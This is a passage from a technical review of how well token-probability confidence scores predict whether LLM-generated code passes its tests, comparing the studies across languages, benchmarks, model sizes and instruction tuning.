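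Minimum token probability beats length-normalised sequence probability in 11 of 15 combinations, and minimum token negentropy wins in all 15. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, the chance of at least 11 wins would be about 6%, and the chance of 15 would be 1 in 32,768. The true probabilities are higher because all five models worked on the same three sets of problems, so the results aren't independent. Still, the case for minimum token negentropy over the averages is much stronger than the case for minimum token probability.

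### Why Python has the highest AUROC

Every score does much better on Python than on Java or SQL. On average, all four scores in the table are slightly higher on SQL than on Java, but the differences are only 0.003 to 0.025, so the two languages are practically tied. These averages don't support Bouchard and colleagues' description of SQL as the hardest language for token-based scores, with Java in between. SQL does look worst for Gemini-2.5-Pro, where length-normalised sequence probability scores 0.588 on Java and 0.529 on SQL. For the other four models, that score does at least as well on SQL as on Java.

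Bouchard and colleagues suggest a reason for the results in each language. SQL's rigid syntax may lead to high token probabilities whether or not the query is right. Java's class declarations and type annotations make programs more alike, which they mention mainly as a problem for methods that compare several samples. Python may benefit from richer training data and a greater variety of possible solutions.

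#### Predictable syntax

Predictable tokens from rigid syntax and boilerplate can dilute a mean, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason length-normalised sequence probability does worse on SQL and Java. If it were, minimum token probability should fall much less than the means outside Python, because tokens with a probability close to 1 have no effect on the minimum. From Python to Java, however, its average falls by 0.11, the same as for length-normalised sequence probability and probability margin. Minimum token negentropy falls by 0.12.

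An explanation based on SQL's rigid syntax must also account for the earlier results on Spider, where the syntax was just as rigid but the plain product of token probabilities reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.80.

#### Training data

In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured how predictable human-written code is in 14 languages, not including SQL. They collected 161 files per language from GitHub projects and calculated each file's perplexity under 18 open models. Java was among the languages with the lowest perplexity. Python ranked between eighth and tenth for every model, and Shell was last for all 18.

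Java code is therefore more predictable than Python code, as the boilerplate explanation requires. The training-data explanation has less support. Kotti and colleagues compared each language's perplexity with its share of the projects in the training data of LLaMA, Meta's open model, and found no significant link. The rank correlation was −0.44, in the expected direction, with a p-value of 0.12, but a test on only 14 languages could easily miss a moderate effect.

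Neither finding is enough to answer the question, because a model could assign very high probability to all its Java code and still assign slightly higher probability to the programs that work.

#### Pass rates

Pass rates differ a lot between languages, but they don't explain Python's higher AUROCs. GPT-4o passes 56% of the Python problems and 57% of the Java ones, yet all four of its AUROCs are 0.06 to 0.12 higher on Python. GPT-4o-mini passes 51% of the Python problems and 56% of the Java ones, and its AUROCs are 0.14 to 0.20 higher on Python. In each comparison, the model is the same and the pass rates are similar, which leaves the language and the benchmark as possible causes.

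#### Different benchmarks

LiveCodeBench mixes easy and very hard contest problems, so a score can do well just by being lower for the hard ones. MBPP's problems are all introductory, so difficulty varies less and a score must reflect something about the program itself to do well.

Memorisation may also contribute. Researchers can use the dates in LiveCodeBench to leave out older problems, but Bouchard and colleagues used all 1,055. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) reports that the release of that size covers May 2023 to April 2025. Many of the problems were therefore probably online before the newer models finished training. A memorised solution tends both to work and to have high token probabilities, which raises AUROC. However, MBPP is older and its solutions are online too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily favour Python.

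The Java pass rates are also odd. On Python, the five models range from 51% to 91%, but on Java they all fall between 48% and 57%, and GPT-4o-mini does better than Gemini-2.5-Pro. Three of the four small open models that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested pass between 66% and 71% of MBPP+, a Python benchmark with stricter tests. It is hard to believe that nearly half of such basic problems are too difficult for Gemini-2.5-Pro in Java. Many of the failures may instead come from vague problem descriptions, faults in the translated tests, or answers in a format that the test software couldn't handle.

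Suppose the true AUROC of minimum token probability on Java were 0.75, as on Python. By the formula for wrong labels in the first section, about 44% of the programs labeled "fail" would have to work for wrong labels alone to lower it to 0.64. Gemini-2.5-Pro's true pass rate would then be about 74%, which is quite plausible for introductory problems. Wrong labels could therefore account for the whole gap between Python and Java, though this calculation doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

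### Holding the tasks fixed

The best way to separate the effect of the language from that of the benchmark is to use the same problems in several languages, or different problems in the same language. Rathnasuriya and Yang's results allow the second comparison, because they calculated the AUROC of perplexity for two sets of Python problems. This AUROC is equivalent to that of length-normalised sequence probability.

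| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.670 | 0.568 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 0.623 | 0.561 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 0.630 | 0.517 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.617 | 0.622 |
| Average | 0.635 | 0.567 |

AUROC is 0.06 to 0.11 lower on MBPP+ than on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, although both benchmarks are in Python. OpenCoder's drop is about as large as the average gap between Python and Java in Bouchard and colleagues' study. Their Java problems are translations of MBPP, and the average of 0.60 on Java is no worse than the scores for small models on similar Python problems.

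*Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the first comparison. It tested four models on 569 Python and 564 Java problems, most of them from MBXP and the rest from HumanEval-X, which are multilingual versions of MBPP and HumanEval. The AUROCs of the average token probability and of the product of the token probabilities were as follows.

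| Model | Average, Python | Average, Java | Product, Python | Product, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 0.566 | 0.556 | 0.543 | 0.531 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.584 | 0.534 | 0.571 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.521 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.513 | 0.562 |

The average token probability has a mean AUROC of 0.558 on Python and 0.550 on Java. Each value has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference is negligible. The AUROC is higher on Python for three models and higher on Java for one.

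These results call for caution, partly because all the values are so close to 0.5 that a difference between languages had little room to appear. Li and colleagues also labelled problems instead of programs, counting a problem as passed if any of five attempts worked and averaging the confidence score over several programs. This tests whether token probabilities indicate which problems a model can solve, a related but different task from the one here.

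On MBPP-style problems, AUROCs are similar across studies and across Python and Java. The mean-based scores average 0.57 on Python in Rathnasuriya and Yang's study, 0.56 on Python and 0.55 on Java in Li and colleagues', and 0.60 on Java in Bouchard and colleagues'. The benchmark therefore seems to explain the low AUROCs on Java better than the language does. SQL is harder to judge because contest problems don't translate naturally into database queries.

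MBPP's short descriptions may be part of the problem. Li and colleagues print a Java example whose description is only a request for "the nth newman-shanks-williams prime number". If a description doesn't specify what the function should return, a model can assign high probability to a reasonable program that fails the tests.

### Other languages

Campos and colleagues cover the widest range of languages. They had three open reasoning models write ten solutions to each problem in LiveCodeBench, in MultiPL-E's versions of HumanEval and in McEval, a benchmark with 40 languages. They scored each output, including any written reasoning, by its length-normalised sequence probability. They report calibration instead of AUROC, so their results don't show how well the score ranks programs within each language.

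The same score can mean very different things in different languages. For Qwen3-Coder on McEval, the typical gap between the raw score and the share of working programs was about 25 percentage points in Python, 36 in C and 75 in Rust. Since the scores were generally too high, only a small share of the Rust programs can have worked. A Python program with a score of 0.95 was therefore much more likely to work than a Rust program with the same score. The score could rank programs badly in a list that mixes the two languages, even if it ranked them well within each language.

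*PROBE* (2026) also found large differences in pass rates between languages. Every model did best in Python, followed by C++ and Java at similar levels, then C, and then Rust. The gap between Rust and the rest was widest for the smaller models.

Strong models vary less between languages. *PerfArena* (2026) gave models the same LeetCode problems in seven languages and examined 1,287 model-problem pairs. In 89.2% of pairs, the model passed in every language. In 10.3% it passed in some and failed in others, and in 0.5% it failed in all of them. So when a model failed a problem in one language, it had nearly always solved it in another. The possible causes *PerfArena* lists are language-specific mistakes, timeouts in slower languages, and chance, since each model had only one attempt per language.

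Token-based scores may do well on mixed benchmarks partly because they track problem difficulty. If a model can solve almost every problem and fails only occasionally, difficulty is less useful for predicting which programs are broken. There are also fewer failures to test a score on, so its AUROC is less precise.

Two existing resources would make a proper comparison of languages fairly easy. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) converted LiveCodeBench's Python tasks into equivalent tasks in other languages, for twelve languages in total, and tested 24 models on them. It found signs that models overfit to Python and that contamination differs between languages, so even identical tasks aren't equally familiar in each language. Campos and colleagues have released the token probabilities and test results for their 171,420 outputs. Someone could use these to calculate each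 score's AUROC for every language in that dataset without generating new code.

### Limits of the comparison

Bouchard and colleagues tested five models, all of them closed models from OpenAI or Google. How much minimum token probability helps differs between the two companies' models, so the results may not carry over to models from other developers. Each problem is a single request with a single answer, so the study doesn't cover programs that span several files or coding agents that run their code and revise it.

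Bouchard and colleagues don't state how they set the Gemini models' "thinking", the reasoning these models can write before they answer. This setting could affect the scores considerably. If a model has already worked out the solution in its reasoning, the final program may be little more than a copy of that solution, with high token probabilities even where the solution is wrong. Any uncertainty would appear in the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, which a score based only on the final program doesn't include.

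The study also leaves out the unnormalised product of token probabilities. In Ramachandran and Sarawagi's experiments on SQL, the product was clearly better than the minimum and both means. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Python and Java, it was worse than the average token probability in all eight comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.03. Bouchard and colleagues could calculate it for their programs from the token probabilities they already used for the other scores.

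## Model size and instruction tuning

Stronger models write more working programs, but their token probabilities aren't necessarily a better guide to which programs work. Bouchard and colleagues tested three tiers of Gemini 2.5 (Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro) and two of GPT-4o. Google and OpenAI don't disclose how many parameters these models have, so the tiers can be compared by ability and price but not by size.

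### The Gemini and GPT-4o tiers

On Python, the pass rate rises from 67% for Flash-Lite to 87% for Flash and 91% for Pro. Across these models, the AUROC of length-normalised sequence probability falls from 0.761 to 0.691 to 0.580. The AUROC of probability margin falls from 0.762 to 0.668 to 0.554, which is barely better than guessing. The AUROC of minimum token probability hardly changes, at 0.783, 0.773 and 0.762.

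The fall in length-normalised sequence probability is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop is 0.07 ± 0.05 from Flash-Lite to Flash and 0.11 ± 0.07 from Flash to Pro, with margins of error calculated using Hanley and McNeil's approximation. The total drop for minimum token probability is 0.02, well within its margin of error of about 0.05.

The table gives the change in AUROC from the weakest to the strongest tier of each family.

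| Tiers | Language | LNSP | Margin | Minimum probability | Minimum negentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite to Pro | Python | −0.181 | −0.208 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Flash-Lite to Pro | Java | −0.049 | −0.005 | −0.087 | −0.030 |
| Flash-Lite to Pro | SQL | −0.129 | −0.112 | −0.039 | −0.089 |
| GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o | Python | −0.028 | −0.003 | −0.033 | −0.011 |
| GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o | Java | +0.066 | +0.087 | +0.048 | +0.021 |
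| GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o | SQL | −0.032 | −0.057 | +0.007 | +0.019 |

All 12 Gemini changes are negative, but the pattern differs between languages. On SQL, nearly all of the drop in length-normalised sequence probability comes between Flash-Lite and Flash, where the pass rate rises from 24% to 45%. Flash and Pro have the same pass rate and almost the same AUROC. On Java, the minimum falls more than the averages, the reverse of Python. Flash also has a lower length-normalised score than Pro on Java. All three Gemini models pass about half of the Java problems, so they hardly differ in ability there.

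The GPT-4o pair has no consistent trend. The larger model's scores are all slightly worse on Python, all better on Java and mixed on SQL. Most of these differences are within sampling error, and the two models' pass rates are never more than eight percentage points apart, so the pair is a weak test of how the scores change as models improve.

### Why the averages might get worse

Part of the drop may occur because the scores mostly track difficulty, which is less useful once a model solves nearly everything. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated how much difficulty alone can contribute to AUROC. They gave each of 100,000 imaginary questions a random chance of a correct answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and used that chance as the confidence score. The score used no information about the answers but still had an AUROC of 0.83.

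Their simulation is easy to extend to stronger models. If the chance of failure is spread evenly between 0 and $b$, the pass rate is $1 - b/2$, and a score that follows difficulty perfectly has

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{2/3 - b/4}{1 - b/2}.$$

Setting $b$ to match the Python pass rates gives predicted AUROCs of 0.75 for Flash-Lite, 0.69 for Flash and 0.68 for Pro. The first two are very close to the observed values for length-normalised sequence probability, but Pro's observed 0.58 is much lower than predicted. The even spread is also an assumption, and a model that nearly always solves most problems and nearly always fails the rest would have a high AUROC under such a score.

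The bigger problem for this explanation is that a narrower range should hurt every score, but the performance of minimum token probability barely changed. Bouchard and colleagues also tested a method that samples ten more programs and asks a model whether each one does the same thing as the original. Its AUROC on Python was 0.859 for Flash-Lite and 0.826 for Pro. Pro's failures are therefore still fairly easy to detect, and the averaged scores have a problem specific to them.

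The length-normalised score remained weak for Pro even when averaged over more programs. Bouchard and colleagues also took the mean of this score over the original program and the ten samples. On Python, this raised AUROC from 0.729 to 0.821 for GPT-4o and from 0.761 to 0.809 for Flash-Lite, but only from 0.580 to 0.594 for Pro.

Pro's scores also aren't higher overall. A score's average can't differ from the pass rate by more than the expected calibration error (ECE), which is 0.015 for Pro's length-normalised score on Python, so that average must be between about 0.89 and 0.93. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 0.92 for both Flash-Lite and Flash, and their averages are probably close to it because these scores are mostly too high. The average score is therefore about the same in all three tiers, but the gap in scores between working and broken programs disappears.

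The minimum token probability mostly underestimates the chance that the code is correct, so subtracting the expected calibration error (ECE) from the pass rate gives an estimate of the average minimum. This estimate is 0.17 for Flash-Lite, 0.14 for Flash and 0.09 for Pro. Under greedy decoding, a token with such a low probability is more likely to be a variable name or a word in a comment than an operator.

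Program length could explain both patterns. If Pro fails mostly on problems that need long programs, minimum token probability could remain useful partly because it reflects length, while the averaged scores adjust for it. This is a guess, because Bouchard and colleagues don't report program lengths. Computing the AUROC of token count alone would test it.

### Open models of known size

Lin and colleagues tested six model families, each in two sizes, on code revision tasks. The table shows Brier skill scores calculated from their results for repairing ordinary bugs. The scores are for minimum token probability after Platt scaling, with correctness measured by exact match and by edit progress.

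| Family | Parameters (billions) | Exact-match rate | Skill, exact match | Skill, edit progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 → 70 | 32.9% → 34.5% | 0.28 → 0.20 | 0.13 → 0.18 |
| CodeLlama | 7 → 70 | 32.3% → 40.5% | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.11 → 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 → 72 | 26.6% → 27.9% | 0.23 → 0.20 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 → 32 | 28.8% → 32.8% | 0.32 → 0.18 | 0.15 → 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-LLM | 7 → 67 | 13.6% → 35.3% | 0.06 → 0.17 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
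| DeepSeek-Coder | 7 → 33 | 30.5% → 38.0% | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.22 |

For exact match, skill rises with model size in three families and falls in three. Lin and colleagues give Brier scores to two decimals, so rounding could account for the changes in CodeLlama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder. For edit progress, skill rises in four families, stays the same in one and falls in one. Llama 3.1's skill falls on one measure and rises on the other. The larger model nearly always writes more correct revisions, but its minimum token probability isn't reliably more informative.

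On vulnerability repair, judged by static checks, the minimum token probability has almost no skill, so there is little to compare by model size or instruction tuning. Its skill is between about −0.05 and 0.05 for all of these models except two, for which the curve gave every revision practically the same probability.

Three studies from earlier sections also include pairs of models that differ in size, and they are closer to the present task because they judge correctness by running the code. In *Code Is More Than Text*, the AUROC of mean entropy was 0.15 lower for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-14B, and the AUROCs of the two scores based on the most uncertain tokens were 0.13 lower. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Python and Java, average token probability did better with the larger model in two of four comparisons and worse in the other two.

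Of the three experiments, Ramachandran and Sarawagi's SQL experiment isolates the effect of model size best. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B scored the same finished queries with the same labels, so only the scoring model changed. With the larger model, the product of token probabilities improved by 0.012 on Spider and 0.001 on BIRD, while the minimum and both means got slightly worse on both benchmarks, by 0.005 to 0.040. An almost ninefold increase in parameters therefore made very little difference to how well these scores ranked a given set of queries. The result may not carry over to a larger model that writes its own code, because such a model also makes different mistakes.

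These results do not amount to a controlled comparison of model sizes. That would require testing four or five sizes from one family on the same problems, with greedy decoding and real tests. Qwen2.5-Coder would be a natural choice because its weights are public and Lin and colleagues already used two of its sizes.

### Entropy and scale

A different kind of evidence covers many more sizes. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared how uncertain models are about their own writing with how well they predict human writing. Their calibration error is

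$$\text{error} = H - \mathcal{L},$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p_j$ over tokens the model samples itself, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the same average over tokens that people wrote. An error of zero means that the model is as uncertain about its own text as it should be, given how well it predicts real text.

The study covered four families of base models (models without instruction tuning), from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. For code, each model got a contest problem and the first 128 tokens of a human solution, then continued the solution for up to 1,024 tokens. For comparison, the models continued Wikipedia passages and short stories. Each test used 5,000 examples.

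The models were generally too uncertain about their own writing, and the error grew as the text got longer. Cao and colleagues attribute this to mistakes that build up. Once a model samples an odd token, it has to continue from a context unlike anything in its training data, which makes further odd tokens more likely.

On code, the error shrank as models got larger. It followed a power law,

$$\text{error} \approx C\,N^{-k},$$

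with $N$ the number of parameters. The exponent $k$ was about 0.2 for the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, and about 0.35 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore had 63% of the error in the older families and 45% in the newer ones. On ordinary text, $k$ was about 0 for the older families and 0.13 for the newer ones, so size helped much less.

Cao and colleagues offer a simple theory for the difference, which assumes that a model goes wrong whenever it writes a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of writing such a token shrinks with the amount of training data $m$ as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. In their data, $\alpha$ was about 1 for text and 1.5 for code. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the exponent is −0.33, close to what they measured in the newer families. Rare tokens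 make up a smaller share of code than of text, so more training data covers them faster. They caution that three datasets aren't enough to establish the relationship.

Averaging $-\log p_j$ over a program gives the negative logarithm of length-normalised sequence probability, so these results describe the typical level of that score. They don't show whether it separates working programs from broken ones. The models also sampled their text, while most of the studies here use greedy decoding, which avoids most of the odd tokens that cause the error.

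That difference in what "calibration" means may explain why the literature appears to report more benefit from model size than the AUROC results show. Xia and colleagues cite several studies that found better calibration in larger models. Lin and colleagues summarise earlier work similarly, but only for cases where performance is still far from its ceiling, and add that extensive post-training often makes calibration worse.

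### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a base model to follow requests. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+. They computed AUROC for average token probability and average entropy, with intervals from a paired bootstrap.

| Model | Score | AUROC, base | AUROC, tuned | Change (95% interval) |
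|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder | average probability | 0.523 | 0.509 | −0.014 (−0.091 to 0.065) |
| OpenCoder | average entropy | 0.492 | 0.524 | +0.032 (−0.047 to 0.114) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | average probability | 0.439 | 0.565 | +0.126 (0.045 to 0.209) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | average entropy | 0.442 | 0.567 | +0.126 (0.044 to 0.208) |

OpenCoder became more confident, but its confidence did not separate failing programs from working ones any better. The average token probability of its failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and their average entropy fell from 0.48 to 0.24. The scores for its working programs shifted by a similar amount, so the gap between the two groups stayed about the same. The intervals are too wide to rule out a real change of 0.05 in either direction.

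DeepSeek-Coder's failing programs also got higher probabilities after tuning, but its AUROC improved to 0.57, which is still poor. The base model's scores had been worse than guessing, because its failing programs tended to score higher than its working ones. One possible cause is that a base model can fall into a loop instead of stopping, and repeated text is very predictable. If tuning removed such programs, AUROC would rise even if the scores were no better at separating working from failing programs among the rest. Rathnasuriya and Yang don't test this explanation.

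The two versions of a model also fail on different programs, so the rise from 0.87 to 0.92 reflects both higher probabilities for similar code and a different set of failures. Having both versions score the same fixed programs, as Ramachandran and Sarawagi did with different sizes of Llama, could separate these effects.

The combined effect is what matters to someone using an acceptance threshold. A threshold of 0.90 would reject a typical failing program from base OpenCoder but accept one from the tuned version. Rathnasuriya and Yang therefore recommend rechecking uncertainty scores after every model update.

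Cao and colleagues found the same general shift in a different setting. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of a model's own writing and made the model worse at predicting human writing, as did lowering the temperature. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect was stronger for larger models, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy instead of too much. This relationship with size did not hold across the other families.

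### Reasoning before writing the code

If a model first chooses its approach in written reasoning, the final code may get high token probabilities whether or not the approach is right. Bouchard and colleagues' experiment does not test this hypothesis.

It isn't clear how much the Gemini models reasoned, so we can't tell whether reasoning explains Gemini-2.5-Pro's poor averages on Python. Bouchard and colleagues report an average cost of about $0.002 for one Python program from Gemini-2.5-Flash, at a price of $2.50 per million output tokens. That pays for at most about 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning on contest problems. Either reasoning was turned off or very short, or the reported cost doesn't include it.

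The scores also don't fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, that earlier reasoning makes the final code nearly certain. If it did, Pro's length-normalised score should be close to 1, but it averages at most about 0.93 on Python, and a typical Pro program has at least one very low-probability token. On SQL, Pro averages about 0.97, but Flash's average is about the same.

A weaker version could still be true, in which reasoning settles the algorithm but leaves names, comments and layout open. The remaining uncertainty would then mostly be about wording, so an average over all tokens would contain little information about correctness. This fits Pro's averages on Python, but it should also weaken the minimum token probability, which still has an AUROC of 0.762. The minimum would have to reflect something else that is related to correctness, such as length.

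Zhu and colleagues got poor results when they chose whole programs by average margin. The model reasoned before writing each program, so this is indirect evidence that averages can fail after reasoning. But Zhu and colleagues didn't run the same selection without reasoning, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

With open models, one could test this directly by computing a finished program's token probabilities twice, once after the prompt alone and once after the prompt plus the model's reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, the reasoning should raise the probabilities of working and broken programs by similar amounts, and AUROC should fall. A first check that needs less compute would be to score the reasoning and the code separately in Campos and colleagues' released data and see which better predicts whether the program passes.

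## Why wrong programs can score high and correct ones low

A model calculates token probabilities without running the code, so a program that fails its tests can score high because all its tokens are likely, and a correct program can score low because it contains several unlikely ones.

### Fluent mistakes and harmless surprises

Suppose a task asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. This function compares each number only with the next one:

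```python
def has_close_pair(xs, limit):
    for i in range(len(xs) - 1):
        if abs(xs[i] - xs[i + 1]) < limit:
            return True
    return False
```

Suppose a program should check whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given limit, but it compares only neighbouring elements. For the list `[1.0, 5.0, 1.1]` and a limit of 0.5, it returns `False`, although 1.0 and 1.1 are only 0.1 apart. Every line is still easy to predict, because loops over neighbouring elements are very common in Python and this one would be right if the list were sorted. Rathnasuriya and Yang show a real case in which CodeLlama wrote two solutions to the same task, one comparing all pairs and one comparing only adjacent elements. Their average token probabilities were similar, but only the first passed.

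A model can also write a good solution to the wrong problem. In another example, the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, and the prompt told OpenCoder to answer only if it was more than 95% confident. OpenCoder instead wrote a program that checks whether a number is the sum of two squares.

The opposite error is a low score for a program that works:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
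    tally = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            tally += 1
    return tally
```

The variable `tally` could just as well be called `count` or `evens`, or the model could have used `sum` and needed no variable. If `tally` has a probability of 0.35, the program's minimum token probability is at most 0.35.

### Which choices change the result

A short calculation shows why token probabilities can't separate these cases. Let $V$ be the chance that the program passes if the model finishes it by sampling from the current point. Before the next token, this chance is an average over the tokens the model might write, weighted by their probabilities:

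$$V_{\text{before}} = \sum_v P(v)\,V_{\text{after}}(v)$$

The scores use only $P(v)$, but a choice matters for correctness only if $V_{\text{after}}$ differs between the options. In `has_close_pair`, the mistake begins after `range(len(xs)`, where the model writes `- 1` instead of closing the bracket. Suppose `- 1` has a probability of 0.80 and always leads to failure, while closing the bracket always leads to a program that passes. $V$ then falls from 0.20 to 0 at a token with probability 0.80, and all later tokens can have probabilities close to 1. The token `tally` has a probability of only 0.35, but $V$ hardly changes there because the program works whichever name the model picks. Minimum token probability would therefore rank the broken program above the working one.

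Sometimes $V$ is close to 0 from the start, so no single token causes the failure. Rathnasuriya and Yang had each model write 50 programs for every MBPP+ problem at a temperature of 0.8. CodeLlama failed to solve about 90 of the 378 problems in any attempt, DeepSeek-Coder 57, and the other two models 45 to 50 each. These are roughly 37% to 45% of the problems that each model failed in a single attempt. On such problems, nearly all the model's probability goes to programs that fail, so a high-scoring program is no more likely to pass than a low-scoring one. Some problems may also have vague descriptions or faulty tests.

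### Seventeen scores on four open models

Rathnasuriya and Yang calculated 17 scores for programs generated by CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Seven use the token probabilities of one program, and five combine probabilities from up to ten sampled programs. Three compare the text of the samples, and two come from asking a model to judge the code.

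Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the best AUROC ranged from 0.598 to 0.696, and no score was best in all of them. Perplexity did best for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, and a measure of similarity between samples did best for DeepSeek-Coder. A score that adjusts token probabilities for how much they depend on the prompt did best for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+, at 0.681, but did only about as well as guessing for CodeLlama and OpenCoder, at 0.506 and 0.503.

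Some of this reshuffling is probably due to chance. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote 117 working and 47 broken programs on HumanEval+, and with groups of that size an AUROC near 0.62 has a 95% interval of about ±0.09. Picking the best of 17 scores after seeing the results also favours scores that did well by luck, so even 0.696 may be an overestimate. Averaged over all eight combinations, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.60. The score with the highest average, which measures disagreement between sampled programs, has 0.62.

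The 17 scores don't include minimum token probability or minimum token negentropy, which did better than the averages in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison. Other token-based scores could therefore exceed the upper figure of 0.696.

### The gap between working and broken programs

Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared the average token probability of working and broken programs, first over all tokens and then over the 10% of tokens in each program that the model was least confident about.

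| Benchmark | Model | All tokens, working | All tokens, broken | Lowest 10%, working | Lowest 10%, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeLlama | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.703 | 0.651 |
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.642 | 0.607 |
| HumanEval+ | OpenCoder | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.675 | 0.631 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.619 | 0.559 |
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.542 | 0.525 |
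| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.609 | 0.589 |
| MBPP+ | OpenCoder | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.901 | 0.881 | 0.480 | 0.439 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.602 | 0.730 |
| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.511 | 0.498 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.580 | 0.577 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.455 | 0.574 |

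On HumanEval+, the gap over all tokens is only about 0.01. That sounds negligible, but averages over many easy tokens all lie close together, so what matters is how the gap compares with the spread within each group. If the scores in both groups roughly follow a bell curve, with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and standard deviations $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$, then

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}}\right),$$

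where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+, this gives 0.57 over all tokens, in line with the measured value of 0.565.

On HumanEval+, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.6 for all four models over all tokens, and 0.62 to 0.68 over the least confident 10%. On MBPP+, it gives 0.52 to 0.63 over all tokens and 0.53 to 0.61 over the least confident 10%. The gap is several times larger for the least confident tokens, but so is the spread, so the AUROC improves only a little on HumanEval+ and not at all on MBPP+.

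The two measures also overlap a lot. The least confident tenth of the tokens accounts for about half of the all-token gap on HumanEval+ for three models and most of it for CodeLlama.

### More confident when wrong

On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder assigned higher probabilities to their broken programs than to their working ones, and the difference was larger among the lowest-confidence tokens. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance (t-statistics between −4.7 and −10.2). Rathnasuriya and Yang interpret them as a systematic mismatch between confidence and correctness.

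These two models also have by far the lowest pass rates, at 6.5% and 8.2%, but a low pass rate doesn't by itself push AUROC below 0.5. AUROC can also fall below 0.5 when most programs work. In *Code Is More Than Text*, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 81% of HumanEval, yet its mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.376. That result is based on only about 31 failures and is the lowest of 20, so it could be due to chance.

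The low pass rates may instead mean that something went wrong with many of the outputs. *OpenCoder* (2024), the paper that introduced one of the four models, reports much higher BigCodeBench pass rates for the same or nearly the same models.

| Model | Pass rate in Rathnasuriya and Yang | Pass rate in *OpenCoder* |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 6.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.2% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 20.6% | 35.5% |
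| OpenCoder | 23.8% | 40.3% |

DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder reached almost 60% of their published rates, but the two models that showed the reversal reached only 30% and 20%. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) reports an even higher rate for Qwen2.5-Coder, 46.5%. Differences in prompts and settings can change these figures, but a fall from over 40% to 8% is hard to explain without many unusual failures.

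The spread of the scores fits this explanation. For CodeLlama's least confident tokens, the standard deviation is 0.204 among broken programs and 0.094 among working ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it is 0.223 among broken programs and 0.122 among working ones. For the other two models, the spread is nearly the same in both groups. The broken programs from CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, the two reversed models, therefore seem to include a large group with unusually high confidence.

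Repetition could produce such a group. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) shows a greedily decoded CodeLlama output that keeps repeating the same structure. The average token probability rises with each repetition, even though the content changes. An output stuck in such repetition would get a high average, and if the repetition filled more than 90% of the output, it would also raise the average of the lowest 10%. It would not raise minimum token probability, because the uncertain tokens before the repetition remain.

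Missing imports may be another cause. Hugging Face's *BigCodeBench* announcement says that instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4 sometimes omit import statements that the task needs, so the program fails even if the rest is correct. If these failures occurred at random, they would only pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they could push it below 0.5 only if they were more common among high-confidence programs.

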